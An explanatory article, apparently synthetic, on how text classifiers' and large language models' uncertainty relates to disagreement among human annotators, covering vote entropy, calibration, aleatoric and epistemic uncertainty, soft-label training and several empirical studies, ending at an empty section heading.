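# Explaining why language models are uncertain about texts that divide human annotators

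## What are annotator disagreement, model uncertainty and feature attribution?

Programs that sort text into categories, such as offensive and inoffensive, learn from examples labelled by people called annotators, who often disagree. One annotator might read the message "love you, idiot" as an insult and label it offensive, while another reads it as a joke between friends and labels it inoffensive. Neither is obviously wrong, because the right label depends partly on the reader. Subjective texts like this are common in work on hate speech, irony, emotion and stance (whether a text is for or against something).

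A language model trained on annotators' labels gives each possible label a probability. It might put "offensive" at 0.95 for one message and at 0.52 for another, which means it is uncertain about the second. A natural guess is that models are uncertain about the same messages that divide people. If they are, we would also like to know which words are responsible, perhaps "idiot" or the clash between "idiot" and "love". Feature attribution methods are an obvious tool to try because they score each word's contribution to a model's output.

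In the doctoral thesis proposal *Towards Multi-Perspective NLP Systems*, Muscato (2025) combines these topics in one research question: "What is the relationship between model uncertainty and human disagreement", and how can explanation methods make language models more transparent? Answering it requires separate measures of annotator disagreement and model uncertainty. The explanations also need care, since two attribution methods can rank the words of one text differently for the same model, and this difference may have nothing to do with the annotators.

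### Why annotators disagree

Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, in *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey of the field, collected evidence that people disagree even on fairly objective tasks such as marking words as nouns or verbs. For subjective tasks, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, sorted the causes into four groups, with examples from Twitter:

- Carelessness. An annotator marked "In a singular voice, art across the world" as offensive.
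- Ambiguous wording, which includes sarcasm, metaphor, wordplay and rhetorical questions. One example is "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence."
- Missing context, as when a post comes from the middle of a thread or contains a "them" that refers to nobody in the text.
- Differences of view. Annotators bring their own politics, their own tolerance for threats and their own feelings about swear words.

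A trained linguist then assigned causes to 2,574 tweets on which five crowd workers had split four to one or three to two. Differences of view were the main cause for 1,699 of them, ambiguity for 503, missing context for 360 and carelessness for only 12. Carelessness was probably rare because poor annotators had already been screened out. The linguist worked from the tweets without interviewing the annotators, so "personal bias" often meant that the topic was divisive. A second linguist who labelled 200 of the tweets reached only moderate agreement with the first (a Cohen's kappa of 0.591, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The ranking of the causes therefore seems more reliable than their exact shares.

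About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement, and "love you, idiot" would too. It fits the subtype that Sandri and colleagues call "swearing", where some readers find a word hurtful and others think it no longer is. It also lacks context, because it doesn't show who is writing to whom.

A model that sees only the text could detect some causes of annotator disagreement better than others. It could not detect carelessness, which leaves no trace in the words. Ambiguous wording is the most promising case, because sarcasm and wordplay are at least partly visible in the text. When context is missing, a model could learn that annotators tend to disagree about texts with a dangling pronoun or a bare link, but it could not recover the missing context. Rizzi, Rosso and Fersini (2024), in *From Explanation to Detection*, give an example of two memes with identical text and different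 pictures. Two of three annotators labelled the first meme misogynous, while all three labelled the second not misogynous. Any model that reads only the text must give both memes the same score.

Differences of view are an intermediate case. A model could learn that a topic or a swear word divides people without being able to predict who will take which side. It could also learn a much cruder rule, such as treating swearing as offensive. A classifier that Sandri and colleagues tested had apparently done this. On the tweets in the swearing group, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 89 out of 100 for offensive tweets and 40 for inoffensive ones. Its training data left out the most contested tweets, which may have made the problem worse. A model like this could easily be confident about a text that divides its readers.

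The instructions matter as well as the text. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one written standard. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
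|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa, like Cohen's, corrects agreement for chance. The third group behaved like the first, so the detailed guidelines made the difference, not the phrasing of the question. Most of the disagreement disappeared even though the posts stayed the same. Disagreement in a dataset therefore depends on the texts, the annotators and the instructions together, and two datasets with different instructions are hard to compare. Many datasets don't explicitly follow either approach, so it is unclear whether a split vote reflects two views or one misapplied rule.

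### Hard labels, soft labels and the entropy of votes

Suppose three of five annotators label "love you, idiot" inoffensive and two label it offensive. Researchers usually keep only the majority's choice, "inoffensive", which is called the hard label. A soft label keeps the proportions, 0.6 inoffensive and 0.4 offensive. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training models on soft labels because collapsing the votes forces models into false confidence on ambiguous items. Researchers who treat the spread of votes as information rather than error often call it human label variation.

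Entropy turns the spread into a single number. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, one for each class, the formula is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0. With two classes the maximum is 1 bit, for an even split, and the three-to-two vote above has 0.971 bits. With more classes the maximum is higher. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, use this number as the ambiguity score of a text.

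Many datasets have only about three annotators per text, which makes entropy a coarse measure of disagreement. Three people choosing between two classes can only split three to nothing or two to one, so the entropy of their votes is either 0 or 0.918 bits, even if the underlying opinions vary more finely.

A second problem is that three votes can misrepresent the population by chance. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) models each vote as a draw from a population in which a fixed share of people would choose a given label. If that share is one half and we draw three people independently, the chance that all three say "offensive" is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the chance that all three say "inoffensive" is the same. A text that divides the population evenly therefore gets a unanimous vote a quarter of the time. Conversely, if 90% of people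 find a text inoffensive, three annotators will still split two to one 27% of the time, and the text will then receive the same 0.918 bits as a divisive text with that vote split.

These errors do not average out over many texts. For evenly split texts, the mean entropy of three votes is 0.75 × 0.918, or about 0.69 bits, while the true value is 1 bit. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) reports that earlier work on disagreement had not addressed this finite-sample bias.

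Alies and colleagues plotted their ambiguity scores for a hate speech corpus from the social network Gab and found two narrow peaks, around 0 and 0.6. The second peak looks like an artefact of having only about three annotators per text (3.12 on average), because a two-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.637 when calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Alies and colleagues interpreted the peaks as two distinct groups of texts, one clear and one ambiguous.

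Votes are more reliable with more annotators. With five, a text that divides people evenly gets a unanimous vote only one time in sixteen. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how polarized annotators are, found that the gains in reliability become marginal after about 20 annotators per text, although some variability remained even with far more. Röttger and colleagues say that votes meant to represent a population require dozens of annotators per text, if not hundreds.

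### Confidence, distance and calibration

Like a soft label, a classifier's output gives a probability for each class, so the same measures apply. Confidence is the probability of the predicted label, which is normally the highest one. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the whole output. With two classes, higher confidence always means lower entropy, but with three, outputs with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a confidence of 0.5, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits.

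The simplest way to compare a model with its annotators is to check whether its predictive entropy is high where the entropy of their votes is high, but this ignores which label each one favors. If 90% of annotators find a message harmless and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "offensive", both entropies are 0.469 bits, so they match perfectly even though the model disagrees with most annotators. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing the distributions themselves. It is the entropy of the average of the two distributions minus the mean of their separate entropies. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. In the example, the average is an even split, so the divergence is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

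Calibration is a different and more common test. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

A prediction normally counts as right if it matches the majority vote, which makes calibration error misleading on contested texts. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an imaginary perfect model whose output always equals the annotators' vote shares. If 60% of people choose a label, the model predicts that label with a confidence of 0.6. Because the label is the majority's choice, the prediction counts as right every time. The gap between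 a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 1 is a large calibration error, even though the model has described the annotators exactly.

Baan and colleagues then tested this on a dataset with 100 votes per item, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The perfect model had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained for the task in the usual way, had an error of 0.14 and so looked better. The items were chosen for their borderline votes, which makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary data, but the argument does not depend on the gap's size. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that flattens or sharpens all of a model's probabilities by one common factor, cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03. Its average distance from the human votes fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a well-calibrated model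 can still predict poorly where people disagree.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model's output of 0.5 for "offensive" may mean that half of all readers would take offence, or that the model has learned too little to give a useful answer. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use the same probabilities in both senses, sometimes without making clear which they mean.

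Statisticians have names for the two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain however much training data the model had, given the same input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. One model's output does not separate them, but an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, offers a way to try. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, set out the usual recipe:

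1. Average the members' outputs and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Take the entropy of each member's output separately and average those. This is the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the second number from the first. The remainder is the epistemic part, and it grows as the members diverge.

Here is the calculation for ensembles of two, where each member gives a probability that "love you, idiot" is offensive:

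| Members' outputs | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

The first two ensembles have the same average output, 0.5, and the same total uncertainty. In the first, the members make fairly confident but opposing predictions, so more than half of the uncertainty is epistemic. In the second, both members output 0.5, so all of it is aleatoric. With two members, the epistemic part is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, which is why 0.531 appears again. The formula always gives a single model an epistemic part of 0, but only because there is no other member to compare it with.

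Researchers usually compare annotator disagreement with the aleatoric part of model uncertainty. If half of all readers would find a message offensive, an ideal model should keep giving "offensive" a probability of 0.5, however many examples it is trained on. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement as an indicator of aleatoric uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), Inoshita and Ueno formally test whether the emotions with the highest aleatoric uncertainty are also the ones annotators disagree about most.

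The match is not exact, partly because of the votes themselves. Three votes give a poor estimate of how a population would vote, as shown above. People are also inconsistent with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of over 120 works, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits annotation error into the difficulty of the item, which comes from the text, and two parts that don't: each annotator's stable tendencies and noise that varies from one session to the next.

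Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on the input. The uncertainty about "love you, idiot" would shrink if the model saw the rest of the conversation. It would probably shrink further if the model had to predict one known person's vote instead of a crowd's. Xu and Jurgens describe a family of models that take the annotator as a second input to make such individual predictions.

Training labels are probably the largest practical obstacle. If 60% of readers find a type of message offensive, a model trained on individual votes should predict "offensive" with a probability of about 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. Majority votes would instead label such messages "offensive" about 65% of the time with three annotators, and about 98% of the time with 101. A model trained on the larger panel's majority votes should settle near 0.98, or 0.14 bits, although readers are as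 divided as before. Baan and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that a classifier can at best learn the variation in the labels it observes, or show some variation as a by-product of how it was built and trained.

The ensemble calculation can also mislabel uncertainty. If two members both give 0.5 because their training data lacked a particular slang word, the calculation treats the uncertainty as purely aleatoric, even though better data would have reduced it.

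### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives every word in a text a score for how much it contributed to a chosen output of a model, such as the probability of "offensive". The relevant methods here are post-hoc, which means they are applied after training to models that were not designed to provide explanations. They differ in how they compute the scores. Watson and colleagues observe that the vast majority of explanation methods explain the prediction and not the uncertainty around it. Xu and Jurgens report a similar gap for human disagreement, since most methods explain a single predicted label and do not show why annotators disagree.

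## Are text classifiers uncertain where annotators disagree?

An explanation of a model's uncertainty can only help to explain why annotators disagree if the model is uncertain about the same texts. If we call the model sure or unsure about a text, and its annotators agreed or split, there are four possible cases:

| | Annotators agree | Annotators split |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sure** | The text looks clear to both, although the model may still be confidently wrong. | The model outputs one side's label and hides the disagreement. "Love you, idiot" belongs here if the model simply treats "idiot" as offensive. |
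| **Model unsure** | The model has a gap that people don't share, such as a slang word missing from its training data. | The model's uncertainty matches the disagreement, though the causes may differ. |

The top right case is the most troublesome in practice. Moderators who review only low-confidence predictions would never see these texts.

An explanation requires the bottom right case, but that case can arise by coincidence. For example, people might disagree about a post because of its politics, while the model is uncertain because of its spelling. The disagreement and the uncertainty can also share a cause that has little to do with opinion. According to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), Falk and Lapesa found in 2025 that the complexity of a text drives both human and model uncertainty in labeling moral values.

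Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight image classifiers with human annotators in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* On 50.4% of pictures of everyday objects and 33.5% of pictures of faces, all eight classifiers gave the same label but people disagreed, with one dissenting vote counted as disagreement. The correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55.

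Studies of text also mostly report correlations rather than counts of the four cases. A correlation near 1 would mean that almost all texts fall into the two matching cases, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the model's uncertainty has no linear relationship with disagreement in the votes.

### Weak correlations on three datasets

Alies and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned (further trained) three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, for three tasks: labelling Reddit comments with one of nine emotions (a reduced version of the GoEmotions dataset), Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative, and Gab posts as hateful or not. The training labels were majority votes, so they didn't include how the votes had split. They then measured the correlation between the entropy of the models' outputs and the entropy of the votes.

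They compared a plain model with three common ways to get better uncertainty estimates. A deep ensemble averages its members' outputs. Monte Carlo dropout runs one model many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Label smoothing trains a model on slightly softened labels, such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. As an upper bound, they also trained a model on the full vote distributions. These are the correlations, averaged over the three language models:

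| | GoEmotions | Rotten Tomatoes | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators per text | 2.8 | 5.55 | 3.12 |
| Plain model | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.073 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.216 | 0.167 | 0.084 |
| Label smoothing | 0.155 | 0.135 | 0.046 |
| Trained on full votes | 0.375 | 0.290 | 0.375 |

All of the correlations are positive but low. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that a linear relationship accounts for, so the ensemble's 0.218 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in vote entropy, and even 0.375 corresponds to only 14%.

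To test whether such correlations are useful, Alies and colleagues flagged the 40% of texts with the highest model uncertainty as ambiguous and checked the flags against the votes. On average, the ensemble's flags were wrong for 41.2% of texts, compared with 51.4% for random flags and 37.4% for the model trained on full votes. Giving every text in a dataset the more common answer would be a stronger baseline than random flags, wrong for about 45%.

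The choice of method also changes which texts look uncertain. Alies and colleagues measured BERT's uncertainty on Rotten Tomatoes with the ensemble, dropout and label smoothing, and listed the 100 most uncertain sentences for each method. Only 18 sentences were on all three lists.

The models' confusions matched annotators' disagreements much better at the level of categories. On GoEmotions, the six pairs of emotions that the classifier most often confused included all five pairs that annotators most often assigned to the same comment, such as approval and neutral or annoyance and disapproval. (Alies and colleagues put the overlap between the two top-ten lists at 50%, but the lists they print share nine entries.) A classifier can apparently learn which labels are easy to confuse without learning which texts people will disagree about.

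Inoshita and Ueno also worked at the level of categories, so their results are not comparable with the table above. They sampled many plausible versions of a model's final layer and compared each emotion's average aleatoric uncertainty with how often annotators disagreed about that emotion. The rank correlation was 0.49 with soft labels and 0.56 with majority labels, compared with 0.29 and 0.36 for an ordinary ensemble. They ranked only 23 emotions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.49 correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.78. The result gives some support to the idea that aleatoric uncertainty follows disagreement, but it doesn't show which individual comments are contested.

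In *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019) compared both kinds of uncertainty with disagreement about the emotion in individual photographs of faces. The correlation was 0.30 for aleatoric uncertainty and essentially zero (−0.03) for epistemic uncertainty. We would expect this pattern if disagreement comes from the photograph rather than from gaps in the model's training.

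### How label smoothing can match the votes better and rank texts worse

Alies and colleagues found that on Rotten Tomatoes, label smoothing produced outputs closer to the annotators' votes than the ensemble's were (average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.084 against 0.115), but its correlation with vote entropy was lower (0.135 against 0.212). The same was true on Gab.

Both can be true because a model can get closer to the votes by becoming less confident about everything. Here is an invented example with one clear text and one contested text, where each number is the share or probability of the majority label:

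| | Votes | Plain model | Smoothed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear text | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Contested text | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Average divergence from the votes | | 0.095 bits | 0.072 bits |

The plain model is slightly less confident about the contested text than the clear one, which is the correct order, but its confidence of 0.98 on the contested text is far from the annotators' votes. The smoothed model gets the order wrong. Its predictions are still closer to the votes on average, because its lower confidence reduces the error on the contested text more than it increases the error on the clear one.

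Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this more thoroughly, with five strengths of label smoothing. The dataset was the one Baan and colleagues had used to study calibration, in which each sentence pair has 100 votes. The correlation between model entropy and vote entropy was between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength, about the same as with ordinary majority labels (0.49). Training on the real vote distributions raised it to 0.64. Smoothing did bring the outputs closer to the votes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them fell from 0.226 with majority labels to 0.175 at best with smoothing, compared with 0.136 with real votes.

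With the strongest smoothing, the improvement came from the most contested third of the items, where the model came slightly closer to the votes than a model trained on the real votes did (0.143 against 0.167). On the clearest third, it did much worse than the model trained on the real votes (0.265 against 0.121). Smoothing softens every label by the same amount, so it adds no information about which items people disagree on.

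On GoEmotions, by contrast, the model that Alies and colleagues trained on full votes had the highest correlation of all, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the votes was 0.382, worse than the plain model's 0.342. They suggest the larger number of classes may be the reason. A low divergence is not evidence that a model is more uncertain about contested texts, and the ranking of texts by uncertainty seems more important for explaining disagreement.

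### What a handful of votes allows

These correlations are weak partly because each text has few votes. On a task with two labels, a perfect model would output the exact share of the population that would choose each one. If these shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the texts, the correlation between the model's entropy and the entropy of the votes would be only 0.45 with three annotators per text and 0.59 with five. These limits would shift if opinions were spread differently, but a perfect model's correlation would still be well below 1.

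Researchers call such a limit a noise ceiling, and they can estimate it from real ratings by measuring how well one half of the raters agrees with the other. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) does this for ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the estimated ceiling for any model's correlation with the average rating was 0.74. The tested model reached 0.25, so noise in the ratings explained only part of its shortfall from a perfect correlation.

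Having few annotators per text seems to explain only some of the text classifiers' low correlations between uncertainty and annotator disagreement. On Gab, with about three annotators per text, a correlation of 0.375 may be close to the highest that the votes permit. But because 0.375 was reached on those votes, that limit can't explain why the ensemble trained on majority labels reached only 0.073. Rotten Tomatoes has the most annotators per text of the three datasets and so should have the highest limit, yet the model trained on full votes did worst there.

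Having few votes per item also limits what a model can learn. Kohli trained models on random samples of the 100 votes and tested them against all 100. Ten votes per item gave 87–95% of the available improvement in the distance between the model's predictions and the votes, but the correlation between their entropies took about 20 to 50 votes to level off. The shares of less popular labels are harder to estimate from a few people than the majority label's share. Datasets with three to five annotators, which are the norm, are therefore poorly suited to teaching a model which texts are contested.

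### Why some studies report higher correlations

In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) reported correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 between confidence and annotator agreement on three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. Like Alies and colleagues a year later, they trained on majority labels, but their correlations look much better. At least part of the difference comes from how they defined confidence, as the probability that the model gives to the majority label, averaged over the passes through the training data, whether or not the model predicts that label.

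The average probability a model gives to the majority label can be lower for contested texts even if the model is equally sure about every text. For example, a model might always give a probability of 0.95 to one of two labels, and pick the majority label for 80% of agreed texts and 60% of contested ones. The average probability of the majority label would then be 0.77 for the agreed texts (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05) and 0.59 for the contested ones. A correlation between this probability and annotator agreement would reflect the model's errors, not its uncertainty.

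Anand and colleagues also trained a model that predicts how a particular annotator will vote. It gave lower probabilities to votes against the majority than to votes with it. The pattern reversed on texts where the first model had given the majority label a probability below 0.5. They concluded that the discarded minority votes contain useful information, and they thought the majority was wrong about some texts, such as "Still better that Nero's poetry", which most annotators had labelled offensive. Their interpretation is plausible, but the way they selected the texts probably contributed to the reversal. With two labels, the first model must have given the minority label a probability above 0.5 on these texts, and a second model trained on the same texts would tend to do the same.

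*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gave BERT a separate output for each annotator and used the spread of the predicted votes as the measure of uncertainty. On Gab posts, this spread tracked real disagreement better than the ordinary output probability or Monte Carlo dropout did. The same was true for all six emotions tested, except for joy on the full dataset.

They also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly. On Gab it reached a correlation of 0.47, about the same as the models with one output per annotator. That correlation is a useful benchmark because it suggests how much BERT can infer about disagreement from the text alone when trained to predict it.

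The correlation of 0.47 is far above anything Alies and colleagues obtained on Gab, but the data differed. Davani and colleagues used all 27,665 posts, most of them harmless, while Alies and colleagues used a subset of 4,674, half of them hateful. Including many posts that nobody finds hateful, and that a model can easily recognise as harmless, would probably raise the correlation even if the model judged the difficult posts no better.

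### Training on the votes

If majority labels hide disagreement from a model, the obvious remedy is to train it on soft labels. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained the large versions of RoBERTa and BERT this way on four subjective tasks in *Perspectives in Play*. The table shows how RoBERTa's results changed when soft labels replaced majority labels. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

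| Task | Divergence from votes | Average confidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab | 0.388 → 0.052 | 93.4% → 97.6% | 48.6 → 72.3 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 0.138 → 0.127 | 79.7% → 98.0% | 61.2 → 49.0 |
| Irony | 0.655 → 0.134 | 97.9% → 89.4% | 66.8 → 69.4 |
| Stance of news articles | 0.281 → 0.085 | 70.5% → 62.6% | 45.6 → 61.1 |

Soft labels brought the predictions of both BERT and the other model closer to the annotators' votes on all four tasks. They raised both models' confidence on hate speech and abuse but lowered it on irony and stance.

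Muscato and colleagues attribute the lower confidence to the subjectivity of irony and stance. Their figures don't fit this explanation very well, because the disagreement rate is slightly higher for Gab (69%) than for irony (66%), yet confidence on Gab went up.

The baselines may offer a simpler explanation. The majority-label models had an accuracy of over 91% on Gab, where about 91% of the posts are not hateful. A classifier that labels every post "not hateful" gets an F1 of 0 on the hateful class, and with an accuracy of 91.47% its macro-F1 would be 47.77. The BERT baseline has exactly these scores, and RoBERTa's macro-F1 of 48.6 is only slightly better. The confidence of such a model mostly reflects how common the larger class is, so the rise in confidence on Gab comes from comparing a model that had learned to recognise some hate speech with one that had hardly learned to do so.

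Some of the baselines' divergences also look too large. When a classifier with two labels agrees with the majority, its output can diverge from the votes by at most 0.311 bits, because both put at least half of the weight on the same label. The BERT baseline on Gab has an accuracy of 91.47%, so its average divergence over all posts can't exceed about 0.37 bits, even if every error is as bad as possible. Muscato and colleagues report 0.694. The irony baselines exceed their limits too. The improvements on abuse and stance don't have this problem, so soft labels probably help, but the large improvements on hate speech and irony need checking.

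Average confidence also can't show whether a model is uncertain about the texts that annotators disagree on. A model could become less confident on irony in general while staying confident on the posts that divide people most. Muscato and colleagues left the relationship between uncertainty and disagreement to future work, and examined only a few low-confidence texts with explanation methods. They also dropped all texts without a majority label to keep the comparison with the baselines fair. This removed the evenly split texts, where a model trained on votes should be least confident.

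### Confident errors between hate and offence

Vote entropy is the same for all splits of the same size, but some splits are more serious than others. In the HateXplain dataset, three people labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at the 950 test-set posts on which the annotators disagreed. In 405 of them (42.6%), all the votes were for hate speech or offensive, so the annotators differed only about how bad the post was.

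Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at this boundary. Their statistical test doesn't quite show that, since it compares how often annotators disagree about posts with each majority label. It does show that they disagree most often about posts with the majority label "offensive", the middle category (68%, compared with 51% for hate speech and 36% for normal).

They then trained three versions of BERT: one on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. The accuracies and the average confidence were:

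| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Confidence when wrong at the hate/offence boundary | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. As shown above, the majority of three annotators often differs from the majority of all readers, so even a model that always predicted the view of most readers would often miss the majority label on contested posts.

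The model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 71% in its wrong answers at the boundary, which places many of these posts in the "model sure, annotators split" cell. Soft labels reduced this confidence only modestly. The model with one output per annotator was much less confident, partly because it averages 106 outputs, which lowers confidence whenever they differ. Its accuracy at the boundary was no better (55%, compared with 60% for majority labels). Lower confidence is still an improvement if the aim is to send contested posts to a human moderator. However, the confidence figures cover only the errors and don't show whether confidence was higher on posts that people agreed about.

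### Doubt and difference of opinion

Two texts can have the same vote entropy for different reasons. Annotators may be guessing about one but hold firm, opposing views about the other. If a model's uncertainty tracked only one of these kinds of disagreement, it would correlate weakly with vote entropy, even if it tracked that kind well.

The votes alone can't separate the two, but annotators can report how sure they are. Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, used a dataset of 90 German sentences about women. Each of 43 people rated how hateful every sentence was, from 1 to 7, and how certain they were, from 1 to 5. For each rating, Alaçam and colleagues calculated its distance from the average of everyone else's ratings of that sentence. They scaled both measures to each person's own habits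 and divided the ratings into four groups:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to the others** | 1,137 ratings, e.g. many for "Women are underperformers in our society" | 775, e.g. many for "Women have significantly higher pain tolerance" |
| **Far from the others** | 881, e.g. many for "Women are psychologically not made for complex work" | 570, e.g. many for "The Gender-Pay-Gap is not a problem of sexism" |

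Annotators were confident in about 61% of the ratings that were far from the others. At least in this dataset, most dissent therefore reflected opinion rather than doubt. Sandri and colleagues also found that differences of view are the main cause of disagreement about offensive tweets, and here the evidence comes from the annotators themselves.

To see whether the groups of ratings affect models differently, Alaçam and colleagues trained separate classifiers for individual annotators, leaving out those with too few ratings in the groups, and reduced the weight of one group at a time by 70%. They used a general German BERT model and a version already trained on hate speech. Down-weighting the confident dissenting ratings lowered the general model's F1 score from 0.574 to 0.544, while down-weighting the unsure ratings that were close to the others raised it slightly to 0.592. The hate speech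 model's score hardly changed when the confident dissenting ratings were down-weighted (0.679 to 0.675), but fell to 0.649 when the unsure ratings were.

These differences suggest that doubt and opinion affect training separately, but the evidence is fragile. Each annotator rated only 90 sentences, so a 10% test set has about nine. Under a different weighting scheme, which down-weighted extreme ratings most, down-weighting confident dissent improved the general model to 0.628 instead of harming it.

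The annotators' eye movements provide another way to separate the two. Alaçam and colleagues had recordings of each annotator's gaze while reading the sentences, before rating them. Annotators' eyes stopped more often on sentences they later rated as hateful. Their eyes also stopped more often, and went back over the text more often, when they later reported low confidence. Adding gaze data to the classifiers raised the general model's F1 score from 0.574 to 0.627 and the hate speech model's from 0.679 to 0.694.

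A reader's own doubt affects how they read, but no gaze measure predicted how far their rating would be from everyone else's. Alaçam and colleagues had expected this, because people don't know while reading how others will judge the sentence.

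## Do large language models reproduce human disagreement in their own uncertainty?

The classifiers in the last section learned from annotators' labels. A large language model such as GPT-4.1 can label texts without this training, because a user can describe the task in a prompt. If the model were also unsure about the texts that divide people, it could flag them without anyone collecting human labels. There are three common ways to measure a prompted model's uncertainty, and whether the model seems unsure depends partly on which one we use.

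### Three ways to read a model's uncertainty

Researchers can measure a language model's uncertainty about a label in three ways. First, they can look at the probabilities the model computes for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at the point where the label should appear. Second, they can ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Third, they can ask the model to state a number, such as its confidence or the share of annotators who would call the text offensive.

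Here is an invented example for "love you, idiot", which two of five annotators labelled offensive:

| Method | "Offensive" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.2 | 0.722 bits |
| Ten repeated answers | 1 of 10 | 0.469 bits |
| Stated share of annotators | 0.4 | 0.971 bits |

All three rows could come from the same model. Repeated answers depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, the answers would match the token probabilities on average. At 0.7, a common choice, a probability of 0.2 falls to 0.12, so we would expect about one "offensive" in ten answers. At 0, the model gives its most probable answer every time.

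If the model reasons before it answers, the results of the first two methods can differ much more. Once the reasoning reaches a conclusion, the probability of the matching label may be close to 1. The model could still reach the other label on another attempt, and only repeated sampling would show this.

The stated share is a prediction about people, not a measure of the model's confidence. A model could be 95% confident that most annotators find the message inoffensive and still predict that 40% of them will object. So asking a model how confident it is shouldn't produce the same answer as asking how people would vote.

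*Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) shows that token probabilities can differ greatly from a known probability distribution. When asked to flip a coin, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model both answered "heads" every time, with a probability of almost 1, and asking for a "fair" coin barely changed this. For the roll of a die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96. Token probabilities describe what the model will write, so a model can be nearly certain to write "heads" whatever it has learned about coins. They are also incomplete for many commercial models, and OpenAI and DeepSeek revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

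### Does reasoning help models predict disagreement?

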